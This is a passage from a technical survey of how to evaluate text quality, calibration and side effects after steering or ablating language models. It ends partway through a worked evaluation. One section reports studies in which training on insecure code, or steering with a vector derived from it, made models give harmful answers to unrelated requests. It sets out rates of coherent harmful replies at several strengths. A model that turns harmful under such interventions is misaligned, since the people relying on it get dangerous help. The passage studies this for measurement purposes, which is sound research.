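In an earlier example, MMLU barely changed even though steering ruined the text. A benchmark score can also stay level because the intact model already performs no better than chance. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) removed attention layers from five models. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the intact Llama-2 7B scored 49.4%, and it scored 49.1% with either one or 16 layers removed. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the intact model had almost no accuracy to lose.

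### Relevance to the prompt

A steered or ablated model can display the intended behaviour while ignoring the question. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak measured this by steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, pirates and Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the target trait, for coherence and for relevance.

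Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Bas and Novak also prompted Llama and a GPT-4 model to take on each persona. The two prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. A persona can reduce relevance by itself, for example if a pirate turns every answer towards treasure. The prompted Llama plays the same roles without steering, so its scores show roughly how much of the loss comes from the persona.

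The target scores alone would have hidden the problem. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on the target and prompting Llama scored 87.9.

Bas and Novak's averages probably exaggerate how much careful steering damages relevance and coherence. They averaged over all trials, at steering strengths from 1 to 20, and both scores approached zero at the highest strengths. Expression of the trait peaked at low to moderate strengths, so nobody would choose the highest ones. Their relevance rubric also penalized hallucinations, so some of the lost points may reflect false claims in replies that stayed on topic.

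The loss may not be the same size under ablation, because removing a component does not introduce a subject, while an added vector can pull every reply towards one. The same test works on ablated models, because a judge needs only the prompt and the reply.

### Confidence and explanations

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

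ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the average accuracy and confidence in that bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.85 each and gets 80 right. Its calibration error is 0.05. If an ablation lowers every confidence to 0.55 without changing any answer, accuracy stays at 80% but the calibration error rises to 0.25.

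Tropeano and colleagues measured calibration on eight classification datasets while removing up to 16 attention layers, one at a time. Calibration tended to worsen on all eight datasets for Llama-2 7B and on seven each for Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. On sentiment tasks, calibration often fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. The researchers suggest that small shifts in the logits can change a model's confidence without changing its answer.

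The two Qwen models were less consistent, and their calibration improved on sentiment tasks. This may be because pruning lowered both confidence and accuracy and narrowed the gap between them. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions with a confidence of 0.5 can have a calibration error of zero, so calibration error is only useful alongside accuracy.

The same experiment tested whether explanations of the models' answers remained faithful, meaning they identified the words the models relied on. A method called LIME ranked the words in each prompt by their apparent influence on the answer. Tropeano and colleagues then deleted the top-ranked 10% to 50% and recorded how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. The average fall is called comprehensiveness, and a large value suggests the explanation identified words that affected the answer.

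Removing a single layer from Llama-3 8B barely changed its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which went from 82.1% to 82.0%. But comprehensiveness, a measure of how faithful the model's explanations are, fell from 0.384 to 0.088.

That example is extreme, and further pruning did not make the damage worse. Comprehensiveness was back at 0.342 with four layers removed and was 0.373 with 16 removed. The measure also depends on the model's confidence, so it can fall because a model becomes less confident overall, even if it still relies on the same words. Across models and datasets, faithfulness usually declined as more layers were removed, but a single value is weak evidence about any one ablation.

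Pruning and ablation remove an attention layer in the same way, so both tests apply to ablation unchanged. Calibration takes much less work than the other test, since it needs only the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. But both tests used classification tasks, and neither measures the quality of longer text.

### Effects on neighbouring behaviours

An ablation is most likely to accidentally change the behaviours closest to its target. A model that no longer insults people might also have lost the ability to criticize an argument, and neither an arithmetic test nor a fluency score would reveal that loss.

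#### Spillover between values

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured this kind of side effect with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They steered its answers to 200 questions about climate towards one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or the interests of future generations. A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and decided which placed more emphasis on a given value. Ties counted as half, so 50% means no change. They defined

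net steering effect = target effect − spillover

The target effect is how often the steered answer won on the intended value, and spillover is its average win rate on the other three values. The study compared plain steering with a version that corrects for overlap between the directions. To assess text quality, it measured perplexity under the unsteered model and had GPT-4o rate fluency from 1 to 5 on the first 50 questions.

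| | Target effect | Spillover | Net effect, in points | Mean perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | – | 2.27 | 4.16 |
| Plain steering | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 | 2.48 | 3.98 |
| Corrected steering | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 | 2.60 | 4.00 |

Steering lowered fluency by less than 0.2 points, so the text stayed readable while its emphasis changed. In one example, someone asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. When the plain method steered it towards accuracy, the model argued from cost savings and property value. With the correction, it suggested inspecting the attic and measuring the insulation.

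The net effect improves whenever the other values fall, so it is a poor measure of side effects. Corrected steering has the better net score mainly because its spillover is 42.9%, meaning its answers put less emphasis on the other values than the unsteered model's did. If the aim is to leave everything else alone, a spillover of 49.4% is closer to the ideal of 50%. An ablation study would do better to report each neighbouring behaviour separately, as a distance from the intact model in either direction.

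Large side effects can also cancel out in an average. When Pan and colleagues extended the test to eight values, the net effect of plain steering averaged −3.5 points, but it ranged from −33.4 when the target was accuracy to +11.6 when it was precaution.

They attribute spillover to overlap between the steering directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, directions built by comparing contrasting texts had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another. A similar problem should affect directional ablation, though the arithmetic differs. Suppose an activation h lies entirely along a neighbouring direction u, with length one, and the experimenter removes a direction v whose cosine similarity with u is c. The part of u that remains is

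h′·u = 1 − c²

With a similarity of c = 0.7, the ablation removes 49% of the neighbouring signal, and with c = 0.85 it removes 72%. Computing the similarities before the ablation is a quick way to decide which neighbouring behaviours to test, although later layers may respond to the loss in ways the similarities don't predict.

#### Removing bias without removing recognition

Ablation had uneven side effects in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025). Shan and Mueller wanted Gemma-2-9B to stop linking professions to a race or gender but still recognize which names are common in which groups, so they used name recognition as the off-task test.

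The experiments used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Selected features were set to zero, and several ways of choosing them were compared. The attribution rule selected the 100 features per layer with the largest estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer. The correlation rule selected the 100 features per layer whose activity most closely tracked the demographic group. Another condition set to zero only the features that both rules selected, and a final one only the features selected by attribution but not by correlation.

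The model had to label eight words at a time, putting the label after the word in one format and before it in the other. GPT-2 Large computed the perplexity of the output, and a program counted how many labels came from the permitted list.

| Features removed | Perplexity, label last | Valid labels | Perplexity, label first | Valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +30.0% | 92.5% | −11.1% | 95.6% |
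| Correlation | +4.1% | 95.6% | +0.2% | 99.6% |
| Attribution only, without the overlap | +29.2% | 93.6% | −3.2% | 95.3% |
| Chosen by both rules | −0.4% | 92.4% | +7.3% | 99.7% |

In the label-last format, the attribution rule looks much more harmful than the correlation rule. Both removed 100 features per layer, so the number of features can't explain the difference. The increase barely changed when Shan and Mueller kept the features that both rules had chosen, so the features that only the attribution rule had chosen must account for most of it.

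But perplexity was a poor guide to off-task damage. Removing the attribution features for race and names reduced racial bias about professions by 34.2%, while name recognition fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. Removing correlation features raised perplexity less on average, but removing those for race and professions reduced name recognition to 81.1% and increased the bias by 11.1%.

The outputs were short lists in a fixed format, so these perplexities mostly reflect stray punctuation and spacing. Shan and Mueller chose the measure for that purpose, and the 30% rise is not evidence that the model's ordinary prose got worse. When the format was reversed, perplexity fell instead. The share of valid labels can also miss garbled output, because the program computed it only from the word-and-label pairs it extracted. A line too garbled to yield a pair would not count as invalid.

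Side effects also differed between related behaviours. Removing attribution features for education reduced gender and racial bias by about 10% each, but moved the model's guesses about educational requirements 75.5% further from official statistics. The model now assigned a bachelor's degree to many professions regardless of what they require. Its answers were all valid labels, so only a test of the education task itself could catch the error.

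### Writing about an erased topic

An experimenter who removes a model's knowledge of a topic needs to test separately the text it writes in response to prompts on that topic. The model should do badly on questions about the topic but still write sensible sentences when it comes up, just as a person who knows nothing about virology can answer a question about viruses in clear English.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues made this an explicit requirement in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024). They evaluate erasure in four ways:

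- Innocence means that the model no longer has the knowledge. They test it with multiple-choice questions and by checking whether a simple classifier can still recover the answers from the activations.
- Specificity means that other abilities survive, which they test with MMLU and MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversation.
- Seamlessness means that the model still writes fluently when the prompt concerns the erased topic. A different language model computes the perplexity of the replies.
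- Robustness means that adversarial prompts, written to extract the knowledge, fail to do so.

Their own method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), fine-tunes the model and ablates nothing. It is useful here because it defines what the altered model should write instead. The target probability of a text X is

P_erased(X) ∝ P(X) × (P(X | novice) / P(X | expert))^η

The two conditional probabilities come from running the original model with a prefix that describes the writer as either a novice or an expert. The constant η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.30 without a prefix, 0.10 with the novice prefix and 0.50 with the expert prefix. With η = 1, its new weight is 0.30 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.06, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The technical term becomes unlikely, and the words a novice would use become more likely.

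The results below are for erasing hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. RMU is an earlier fine-tuning method that pushes the model's activations towards random vectors when it processes text about the topic being erased. Random guessing on the biosecurity questions would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | Method | Biosecurity questions | MMLU | Perplexity on the erased topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
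| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 71.2% | 62.1% | 9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 49.4% | 40.1% | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 33.3% | 57.2% | 4.5 |

RMU lowered Zephyr's biosecurity score nearly to the level of guessing and its MMLU score by only a point. These two results look almost ideal, but perplexity also rose fourfold, which is the only sign in the table that the model had trouble writing about the topic.

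In Llama-3-8B, the same method lowered perplexity to less than half its original value. Gandikota and colleagues count lower perplexity as better, but the model's MMLU score fell by 22 points and its MT-Bench score fell from 5.6 to 3.9, so its writing probably did not improve. Text that repeats itself or is bland and predictable could also have such a low perplexity. ELM's perplexity of 4.5 is ambiguous for the same reason, and counting repetitions in the replies would help to resolve this.

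The original model's ordinary replies contain the expert knowledge that the erasure removes, so a fairer baseline would be its replies when prompted to write as a novice. A judge could also score the replies for fluency and relevance, since replies that smoothly change the subject may well have low perplexity.

MMLU is a coarse test of damage to knowledge related to what was erased. It covers 57 subjects, so if all were weighted equally, a 40-point loss in each of two biology-related subjects would lower the average by only 1.4 points. Experimenters who erase hazardous biology knowledge from a model should therefore report its scores on ordinary biology separately.

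Gandikota and colleagues note that most benchmarks for unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) test the removal of artificially created material instead of broad, real topics. Artificial material makes it easier to measure text quality, because researchers can train a second model that was not trained on it and compare its replies with those of the altered model. For a real topic such as biology, they would have to repeat the original training with every relevant document removed.

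### Damage from the replacement value

Even a complete set of off-task tests can't show whether the text broke because the model lost a component's information or because of the value that replaced it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component would have contributed for this input. Spoofing is the effect of the new value on later layers, which process it as information about the text. The new value may resemble the one for a different text, or it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream and produce a state that never occurred in training, which the later layers were therefore not trained to handle.

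Take an invented component that outputs 10 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 12 when it is plural. The two cases are equally common. Later layers use the output x to choose between "is" and "are":

P("are") = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(x − 11)))

The last column gives the average rise in loss when the next word comes from the intact model's distribution.

| Replacement | x | P("are"), singular subject | P("are"), plural subject | Rise in loss, in nats |
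|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 10 or 12 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 16.3 |
| Mean | 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Resampled | 10 or 12 at random | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.05 or 0.95 | 1.36 |
| Optimal | 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of the replacements contains any information about the subject, so they all delete the same information. With the mean, the later layers favor neither singular nor plural. With a resampled value, they strongly favor the wrong one half the time. Zero is far outside the usual range, and the later layers respond to it as they would to a singular subject, but much more strongly. A real model's response to such a value could be much less regular than this formula implies.

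The mean and the optimal constant are the same here because the example is symmetrical, but in general they differ. The mean of several sensible activations can be a combination that the component never produces, and later layers may handle it badly. Optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least harm.

The optimal constant has the lowest expected loss of any replacement chosen independently of the input. A resampled value is a constant picked at random, so its expected loss is an average over constants and can't be lower than that of the best one. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove as much information about the input as the optimal constant does, so any extra loss they cause must come from spoofing.

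*Optimal ablation for interpretability* compared ablation methods by ablating single attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For each component, the paper divided the rise in loss under optimal ablation by the rise under another method.

| Method | Rise under optimal ablation, as a share of the rise under this method (median) |
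|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Resample | 17.7% |
| Mean | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% |

For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant instead of zero avoided about 89% of the harm. Mean ablation did less harm, but the best constant would still have avoided two thirds of that harm.

Counterfactual ablation replaces the component's value with its value on a matching sentence that has different names. This causes little spoofing because the copied value fits the rest of the sentence, but it also preserves most of what the component was doing. The method requires a carefully matched sentence for every prompt, which is rarely practical when a model writes freely.

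These figures come from one small model and one narrow task, and they measure loss on a single word, not the quality of text. The share of damage due to spoofing could differ a lot in a long reply. The best constant also depends on the text used to find it, so one fitted to sentences about Mary and John may work poorly on ordinary prose. A study of text quality should fit the constant on a broad sample and test it on different prompts.

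Zeroing a model's heads can damage its text because zero is a poor replacement value. If a developer plans to release the model with those heads zeroed, this damage matters as much as any other. It is misleading only when a researcher concludes from it that the heads were responsible for fluent writing. Researchers can easily check by repeating the ablation with each head's mean output instead of zero. If the text recovers, the zeros probably caused most of the problem. The heads may still matter to fluency, though, because the mean preserves any constant contribution they make.

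### Size-matched random ablation

Removing enough of any model will damage its text. A size-matched random ablation shows how much damage to expect just from the amount removed. The experimenter removes an equal amount of the model at random, using the same replacement method, and runs the same tests. Two of the aphasia studies used random damage in this way.

The randomly chosen parts should match the target in depth as well as number, since damage often depends on depth. If the targeted heads are all in the first five layers, the random heads should come from those layers too. It also helps to match the size of the heads' outputs, because zeroing a head with a large constant output disturbs the model more than zeroing one that contributes little.

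Ablated directions are especially hard to match with controls. In small GPT-2, whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide, a randomly oriented direction contains on average 1/768, or 0.13%, of an activation's squared length. A direction that tracks a common property of text may contain far more, so ablating one of each would match the number of directions but not the amount removed. A better control would be a direction along which ordinary activations vary about as much as they do along the target direction.

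One random set is not enough, because it may include a vital head or only heads that have little effect. Suppose the experimenter tests 20 random sets, and the targeted ablation reduces insults more than any of them. If the targeted set were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of ranking first.

The invented results below are for a model with ten attention heads ablated to stop it from producing insults. The prompts are written to provoke the model, and a judge scores fluency from 0 to 2. Sets A to E are alternative results that the targeted ablation might produce.

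| Version | Replies with insults | Arithmetic correct | Fluency | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60% | 80% | 1.9 | Baseline |
| Random, average of 20 sets | 57% | 76% | 1.8 | Losing ten heads does little by itself |
| Targeted, set A | 8% | 75% | 1.8 | The effect is specific to insults, as far as these tests show |
| Targeted, set B | 7% | 30% | 1.8 | The heads also matter for arithmetic |
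| Targeted, set C | 8% | 75% | 1.0 | Insults stop and short answers survive, but the prose suffers |
| Targeted, set D | 2% | 5% | 0.2 | The text has broken, so the lack of insults means little |
| Targeted, set E | 56% | 77% | 1.8 | The ablation does no more than random removal |

Removing set A lowers the arithmetic score from 80% to 75%, but removing a random set lowers it by four points on average. At most about one point of the drop could therefore be specific to the heads in set A, and the spread among the 20 random sets would show whether that difference is more than noise. Without the random sets, an experimenter might attribute the whole drop to those heads.

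For sets C and D, the next step is to repeat the targeted and random ablations with mean values instead of zeros. If set D's fluency rises to 1.8 and insults remain rare, the zeros had caused the low fluency and the heads seem to contribute to insults. If fluency stays at 0.2, the information the heads carry is probably important for all kinds of text.

Removing the random sets of heads could also have broken the model. If the average fluency after these removals were 0.2, even a set with no role in insults would probably pass the target test, because incoherent text contains few insults. The experimenter would have to remove fewer heads to learn anything about the targeted ones from the comparison.

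Even if removing the insult heads reduces insults more than removing random heads does, the effect may not be specific to insults, because those heads may matter for many tasks. A stricter control is to use the same selection method to pick ten heads for a different behaviour, such as arithmetic. If removing the insult heads reduces insults but leaves arithmetic intact, and removing the arithmetic heads does the reverse, general importance can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

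## Deciding whether an intervention has collapsed the model

An experiment produces many measures at several intervention strengths, and the measures often disagree. The experimenter's decision about whether the model is usable depends on how quality changes as the intervention gets stronger and on how they combine the scores.

### Quality at increasing strength

Plotting target effect and text quality at several intervention strengths shows whether a model is just short of a breakdown or well past one, which a test at a single strength may not show. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, drew such curves for three models that produce both text and images. They steered each model towards opposites such as happy and sad or clean and dirty, at five strengths in each direction. A judge model compared each steered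 text with an unsteered one and picked the one that showed more of the concept. The judge was told to ignore quality, so a broken text could still count as a success. It scored fluency separately.

On average, the target effect on text peaked at 0.4 of the strength range, where fluency was still about three quarters of the unsteered level. With stronger steering, fluency collapsed and the target effect fell.

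The value 0.4 is not a general limit. Zeng and colleagues chose each range so that the highest one or two strengths in each direction produced broken output, so every curve had to end in a collapse. A strength of 0.4 of the range was a coefficient of 40 in one model and 10 in the other two. They tested text only at steps of 0.2, so the break could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The curve also averages over models and concepts, so it would fall gradually even if the output for each concept broke down suddenly at its own strength.

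Similar curves can be drawn for ablation, with the number of heads or the share of weights as the strength. For a direction v of length one, an experimenter can remove only part of the component:

h′ = h − β(h·v)v

The curve of text quality against β has a natural end, which steering lacks, because the model is intact at β = 0 and the whole component is gone at β = 1. Curves for heads may be more jagged, because each step removes a different part of the model. The quality measure also has to keep getting worse as the text does. A repetition count is unsuitable because it improves again once the model is too damaged to loop.

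### Comparing interventions fairly

Two interventions tested at one strength each are hard to compare, because the stronger one often has a larger effect on the target behavior and also produces worse text. The invented results below are for two ways of stopping a model from insulting people, with fluency scored from 0 to 2.

| Intervention | Fall in insults, in points | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads zeroed | 30 | 1.9 |
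| 10 heads zeroed | 50 | 1.7 |
| 20 heads zeroed | 55 | 0.9 |
| Half of a direction removed | 35 | 1.8 |
| All of a direction removed | 50 | 1.4 |

Removing the whole direction is a poor choice, because zeroing ten heads reduces insults just as much and leaves the text more fluent. The other four settings form the Pareto frontier, because no alternative beats any of them on one score without doing worse on the other. Which of the four is best depends on how someone weighs fewer insults against fluency.

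Neither zeroing heads nor removing the direction is better at every level of target effect or fluency. When both methods produce a fall of 50 points, fluency is 1.7 after zeroing heads and 1.4 after removing the direction. If fluency has to stay at 1.8 or above, removing half of the direction achieves a fall of 35 points and zeroing heads achieves 30. Comparing only 20 zeroed heads with half of the direction removed would hide this and suggest that zeroing heads works better but ruins the text. A paper that reports a single comparison should therefore state the target effect or fluency at which it compared the methods.

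*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) plotted frontiers of this kind for steering methods. With every method, replies followed the prompt less well as steering strength increased. Expression of the target concept mostly kept rising when later layers were steered, but rose and then fell in earlier layers, as in the study by Zeng and colleagues. At any given level of relevance to the prompt, replies expressed the concept most strongly under a method that learned its steering vector from examples.

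Another way to compare methods is to set a minimum quality and report the best target effect above it. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) does this for two models steered to ask particular kinds of question, such as questions about causes. The minimum was an average of 4.5 out of 5 for Llama and 4.9 for Gemma, on a score that combines fluency with keeping to the form of a question. Because the minimums differ, the results show which method is better within each model but not which model tolerates steering better. An average of 4.5 is also possible when one reply in ten scores 0 and the rest score 5.

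Choosing the best strength after seeing the results makes any method look better than it is. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the strength on half of the ten prompts for each concept and reporting the score on the other half. But they chose a separate strength for each concept, and *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) points out that this can hide how sensitive a method is to strength. A method that needs a different strength for each concept may look as good as one that works at a single strength. An ablation study that chose a different number of heads for each behaviour would have the same problem.

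### Coherence cut-offs and the replies that pass

Many studies set a minimum coherence score and count only the replies that meet it. This is common in research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, dropped answers that scored below 50 out of 100 for coherence before calculating the share of the rest that were misaligned.

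Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, kept the cut-off, which they credit to a follow-up study by Turner and colleagues, but calculated the misalignment rate differently. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged the difference between its activations before and after training, and added this average to the original model's activations while it answered 313 harmful requests. They counted the replies that were harmful and scored above 50 for coherence, then divided by all 313 replies, including the incoherent ones.

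The rate rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and 0% at 5. Read by itself, the fall could suggest that stronger steering made the model safe again. Sorting the replies into three groups shows what happened:

| Strength | Coherent and harmful | Coherent, not harmful | Incoherent | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 312 | 0 | 94.1 |
| 3 | 40 | 23 | 250 | 26.4 |
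| 5 | 0 | 4 | 309 | 4.3 |

At a strength of 1, the model gave almost no harmful replies because the steering was too weak to change its behaviour. At 5, it gave none because it produced hardly any coherent replies. One output at a strength of 3 began with the same tag four times in a row. Cao and colleagues warn that such outputs are not refusals and that the falling rate of harmful replies does not mean safe behaviour has recovered.

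Counting only the coherent replies would mislead in another way. At a strength of 3, 40 of the 63 survivors were harmful, a rate of 63.5%. The two rates are linked by

rate among all replies = share that pass × rate among those that pass

which here is 0.201 × 0.635 = 0.128. The higher figure would make the steered model look like an effective source of harmful advice, although four out of five of its replies were unusable. The 63 survivors may also be unusual. If the model stays coherent mainly on short or simple requests, the rate among survivors describes only those requests. Comparing strengths on the same prompts would remove some of this bias, though the steering would still have chosen the prompts.

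Both rates are valid. The rate among all replies measures how likely a request is to get a coherent harmful answer, and the rate among survivors measures how likely a coherent answer is to be harmful. Readers can calculate both if a paper reports all three groups.

These counts matter even more when an ablation is meant to remove a behaviour, because broken text then counts towards success. Finding no instances of the behaviour is convincing only if the replies are coherent. When Cao and colleagues built the steering vector from a model trained on secure code, none of the 313 replies was harmful and all of them passed the coherence test, so broken text can't explain the lack of harmful replies.

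The cut-off hides some damage. In the rubric Cao and colleagues used, a score of 50 means an answer is partly coherent but confused or rambling. If an ablation lowered every reply from 95 to 55, the share that passed would still be 100%. Repeating the calculation with a stricter cut-off, or plotting all the scores, would show the decline.

### Combining scores into one number

A composite score combines several measures so that an experimenter can rank models or choose an intervention strength automatically. The result depends on the averaging method. Suppose a judge scores a reply from 0 to 2 on each measure and gives it 2 for expressing the target concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency. The ordinary average is 1.33, which is fairly high even though the text is unreadable.

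In AxBench, Wu and colleagues avoid this with the harmonic mean, which for three scores is

H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

and counts as 0 if any score is 0. The geometric mean, the cube root of a × b × c, is also 0 in that case. The two differ only when every score is above 0:

| Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
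| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score also depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across replies. AxBench defines the harmonic mean for each reply. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) first averages each score over the five test prompts for a concept, then takes the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose a model writes two replies. One expresses the concept in gibberish and scores 2, 2 and 0. The other is fluent but ignores the concept, and scores 0, 2 and 2. The harmonic mean for each reply is 0, so the model scores 0 under the first method. Averaging first gives 1, 2 and 1, so the model scores 1.2 out of 2 under the second method, even though neither reply was good.

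Even a strict composite score can't show whether a model has collapsed. An intact model that writes excellent English without mentioning the target concept gets 0 on AxBench, and so does a model that repeats the concept's name until the output ends. Wu and colleagues report an average score of 0.89 for prompting and 0.24 for steering with the average difference between examples. The lower score could mean that most replies lacked the concept, that most were broken, or some of both. Distinguishing these cases requires the separate scores, which *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports alongside the combined AxBench score.

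Success on some targets also looks like damage. If the aim is to make a model use more commas, a page of commas scores well on the target but poorly on fluency. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) excluded punctuation and function words from its human study because people could not tell successful steering on them from degraded text. A composite score would penalize a method for achieving such a target.

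#### Rankings that allow for disagreement

Researchers who compare decoding methods face a similar problem, because more varied text is often less predictable. In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of ranking decoding methods by diversity, perplexity and a likelihood-based measure of coherence. They used six intact models with 59 decoding settings each, or 354 combinations. The calculations don't depend on how the text was produced, so they could also rank altered models.

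Two of the approaches start from the strict rule that one method beats another on a prompt only if it is better on at least one measure and worse on none. Very few of the 124,962 comparisons between methods had a clear winner.

The first approach, an extended Bradley–Terry model, turns these wins and ties into a single ranking. It gives each method i a worth πᵢ and estimates the chance that i beats j as

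P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

where ν reflects how common ties are. It almost always puts the methods in a complete order, even if the measures hardly support one.

The second approach, called union-free generic depth, can leave methods unranked. For each possible ranking, it calculates how typical that ranking is of the results on individual prompts. Garces Arias and colleagues applied it to the four methods that seemed best under the first approach. In the most typical ranking, none of the four beat any other. The calculation takes so long that they could compare only a few methods at a time.

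Leaving models unranked is more honest than inventing an order, but it could let a collapsed model go undetected. A looping model has low diversity but excellent perplexity, and the likelihood-based coherence measure may also score it highly. Because the measures disagree, the strict rule wouldn't rank the intact model above it.

The third approach, Q*Text, deals with this by penalizing extreme values in either direction:

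Q = Σ wᵢMᵢPᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with Pᵢ = exp(−kᵢ(Mᵢ − μᵢ)²)

Mᵢ is a measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, wᵢ is its weight, μᵢ is its ideal value and kᵢ sets how harsh the penalty is. If text stuck in a loop has the best perplexity of all, then M = 1. With an ideal value of 0.7 and k = 20, the penalty factor is exp(−1.8), or 0.17, so the text loses most of the credit it would get for being predictable. In one set of examples, a human continuation scored 87.33, while a string of invented words and a passage that kept repeating the same sentence each scored 0.02.

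Q*Text therefore marks both loops and fragments as bad, which neither a repetition count nor perplexity can do alone, but it gives them the same score. Its settings come from human ratings of text from intact models and may not suit ablated ones. The rescaling also depends on which models are in the comparison. If perplexities run from 5 to 50, a text with a perplexity of 20 gets 0.67 before the penalty. Adding one broken model with a perplexity of 1,000 raises the same text's score to 0.98.

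Garces Arias and colleagues acknowledge that a single score can hide trade-offs between the measures, and those trade-offs are most of what an experimenter needs to know about an ablated model. A composite score is useful for picking an ablation strength from dozens of candidates, but experimenters also need the separate scores, because repetitive looping requires a different fix from an ablation that did nothing.

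### A single weight that collapses a model

Some collapses are severe enough to recognize without a cut-off. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues found that zeroing one particular weight of the about seven billion in Llama-7B left the model unable to generate meaningful text. Its perplexity rose by orders of magnitude, and its accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to about chance. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than the critical one, lowered accuracy by no more than a few points.

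This "super weight" is in the down matrix of an early feed-forward block. It helps produce one extremely large activation, which persists through the later layers. Without the weight, the model gives far more probability to common words such as "the". Restoring the large activation by hand repaired only part of the damage.

Here perplexity, multiple-choice accuracy and the generated text all show collapse. Most of the failures in earlier sections were harder to recognize because at least one of these stayed normal. A collapse that shows up only in free text still counts, but needs more evidence to establish.

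The super weight also shows that the amount removed is a poor guide to the damage to expect. A random control is unlikely to reveal such a weight, because zeroing 0.1% of the weights at random has a 0.1% chance of including it, and even 20 random sets have only about a 2% chance. A rule that selects weights by size or importance is much more likely to include it. When a targeted weight ablation destroys a model and random ones don't, it is worth restoring the few most extreme weights and testing again. If the text recovers, those weights caused the collapse, and the rest of the set may have little to do with fluency. Ablating attention heads wouldn't remove the super weight, because it belongs to a feed-forward block.

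### A worked evaluation

Suppose an experimenter has zeroed ten attention heads to stop a chat model from insulting people and wants to know whether the model still works. The procedure below combines methods from this and earlier sections and is not an established standard. Its numbers are invented, and the right limits depend on what the model is for.

1. **Prompts.** Collect 200 prompts that provoke insults and 300 ordinary ones. The ordinary prompts cover six kinds of task: factual questions, explanations, stories, summaries, instructions with a required format, and casual chat. None of them played a part in choosing the heads.
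2. **Decoding.** Sample every reply at a temperature of 0.7, with no repetition penalty and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Rerun replies that reach the limit with 2,048 tokens, to separate long answers from endless ones.
3. **Baselines.** Run the intact model twice with different random seeds, since the difference between the two runs shows how much the scores vary without any damage. Then zero 20 random sets of ten heads from the same layers as the targeted ones.
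4. **Measures.** Take at least one from each family: loss on human text and generated-text perplexity, the share of replies that end in a loop, a judge's scores, a list of symptoms, and written arithmetic as an off-task test.
5. **Limits.** Fix these before looking at the results. In this example, a reply is usable if it scores at least 1 out of 2 for each of fluency, coherence and relevance, so a high score on one can't make up for a 0 on another. The ablation passes if the share of usable ordinary replies falls by less than 10 points. The model counts as collapsed if fewer than 20% of replies are usable in most of the six kinds of task.

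#### Comparing replies in pairs

The intact and ablated models answer the same prompts, so their replies should be compared prompt by prompt. Suppose 288 of the intact model's 300 ordinary replies are usable (96%), compared with 279 of the ablated model's (93%). Only the intact model's reply is usable on 14 prompts, and only the ablated model's is usable on 5. The models have the same result on the other 281.

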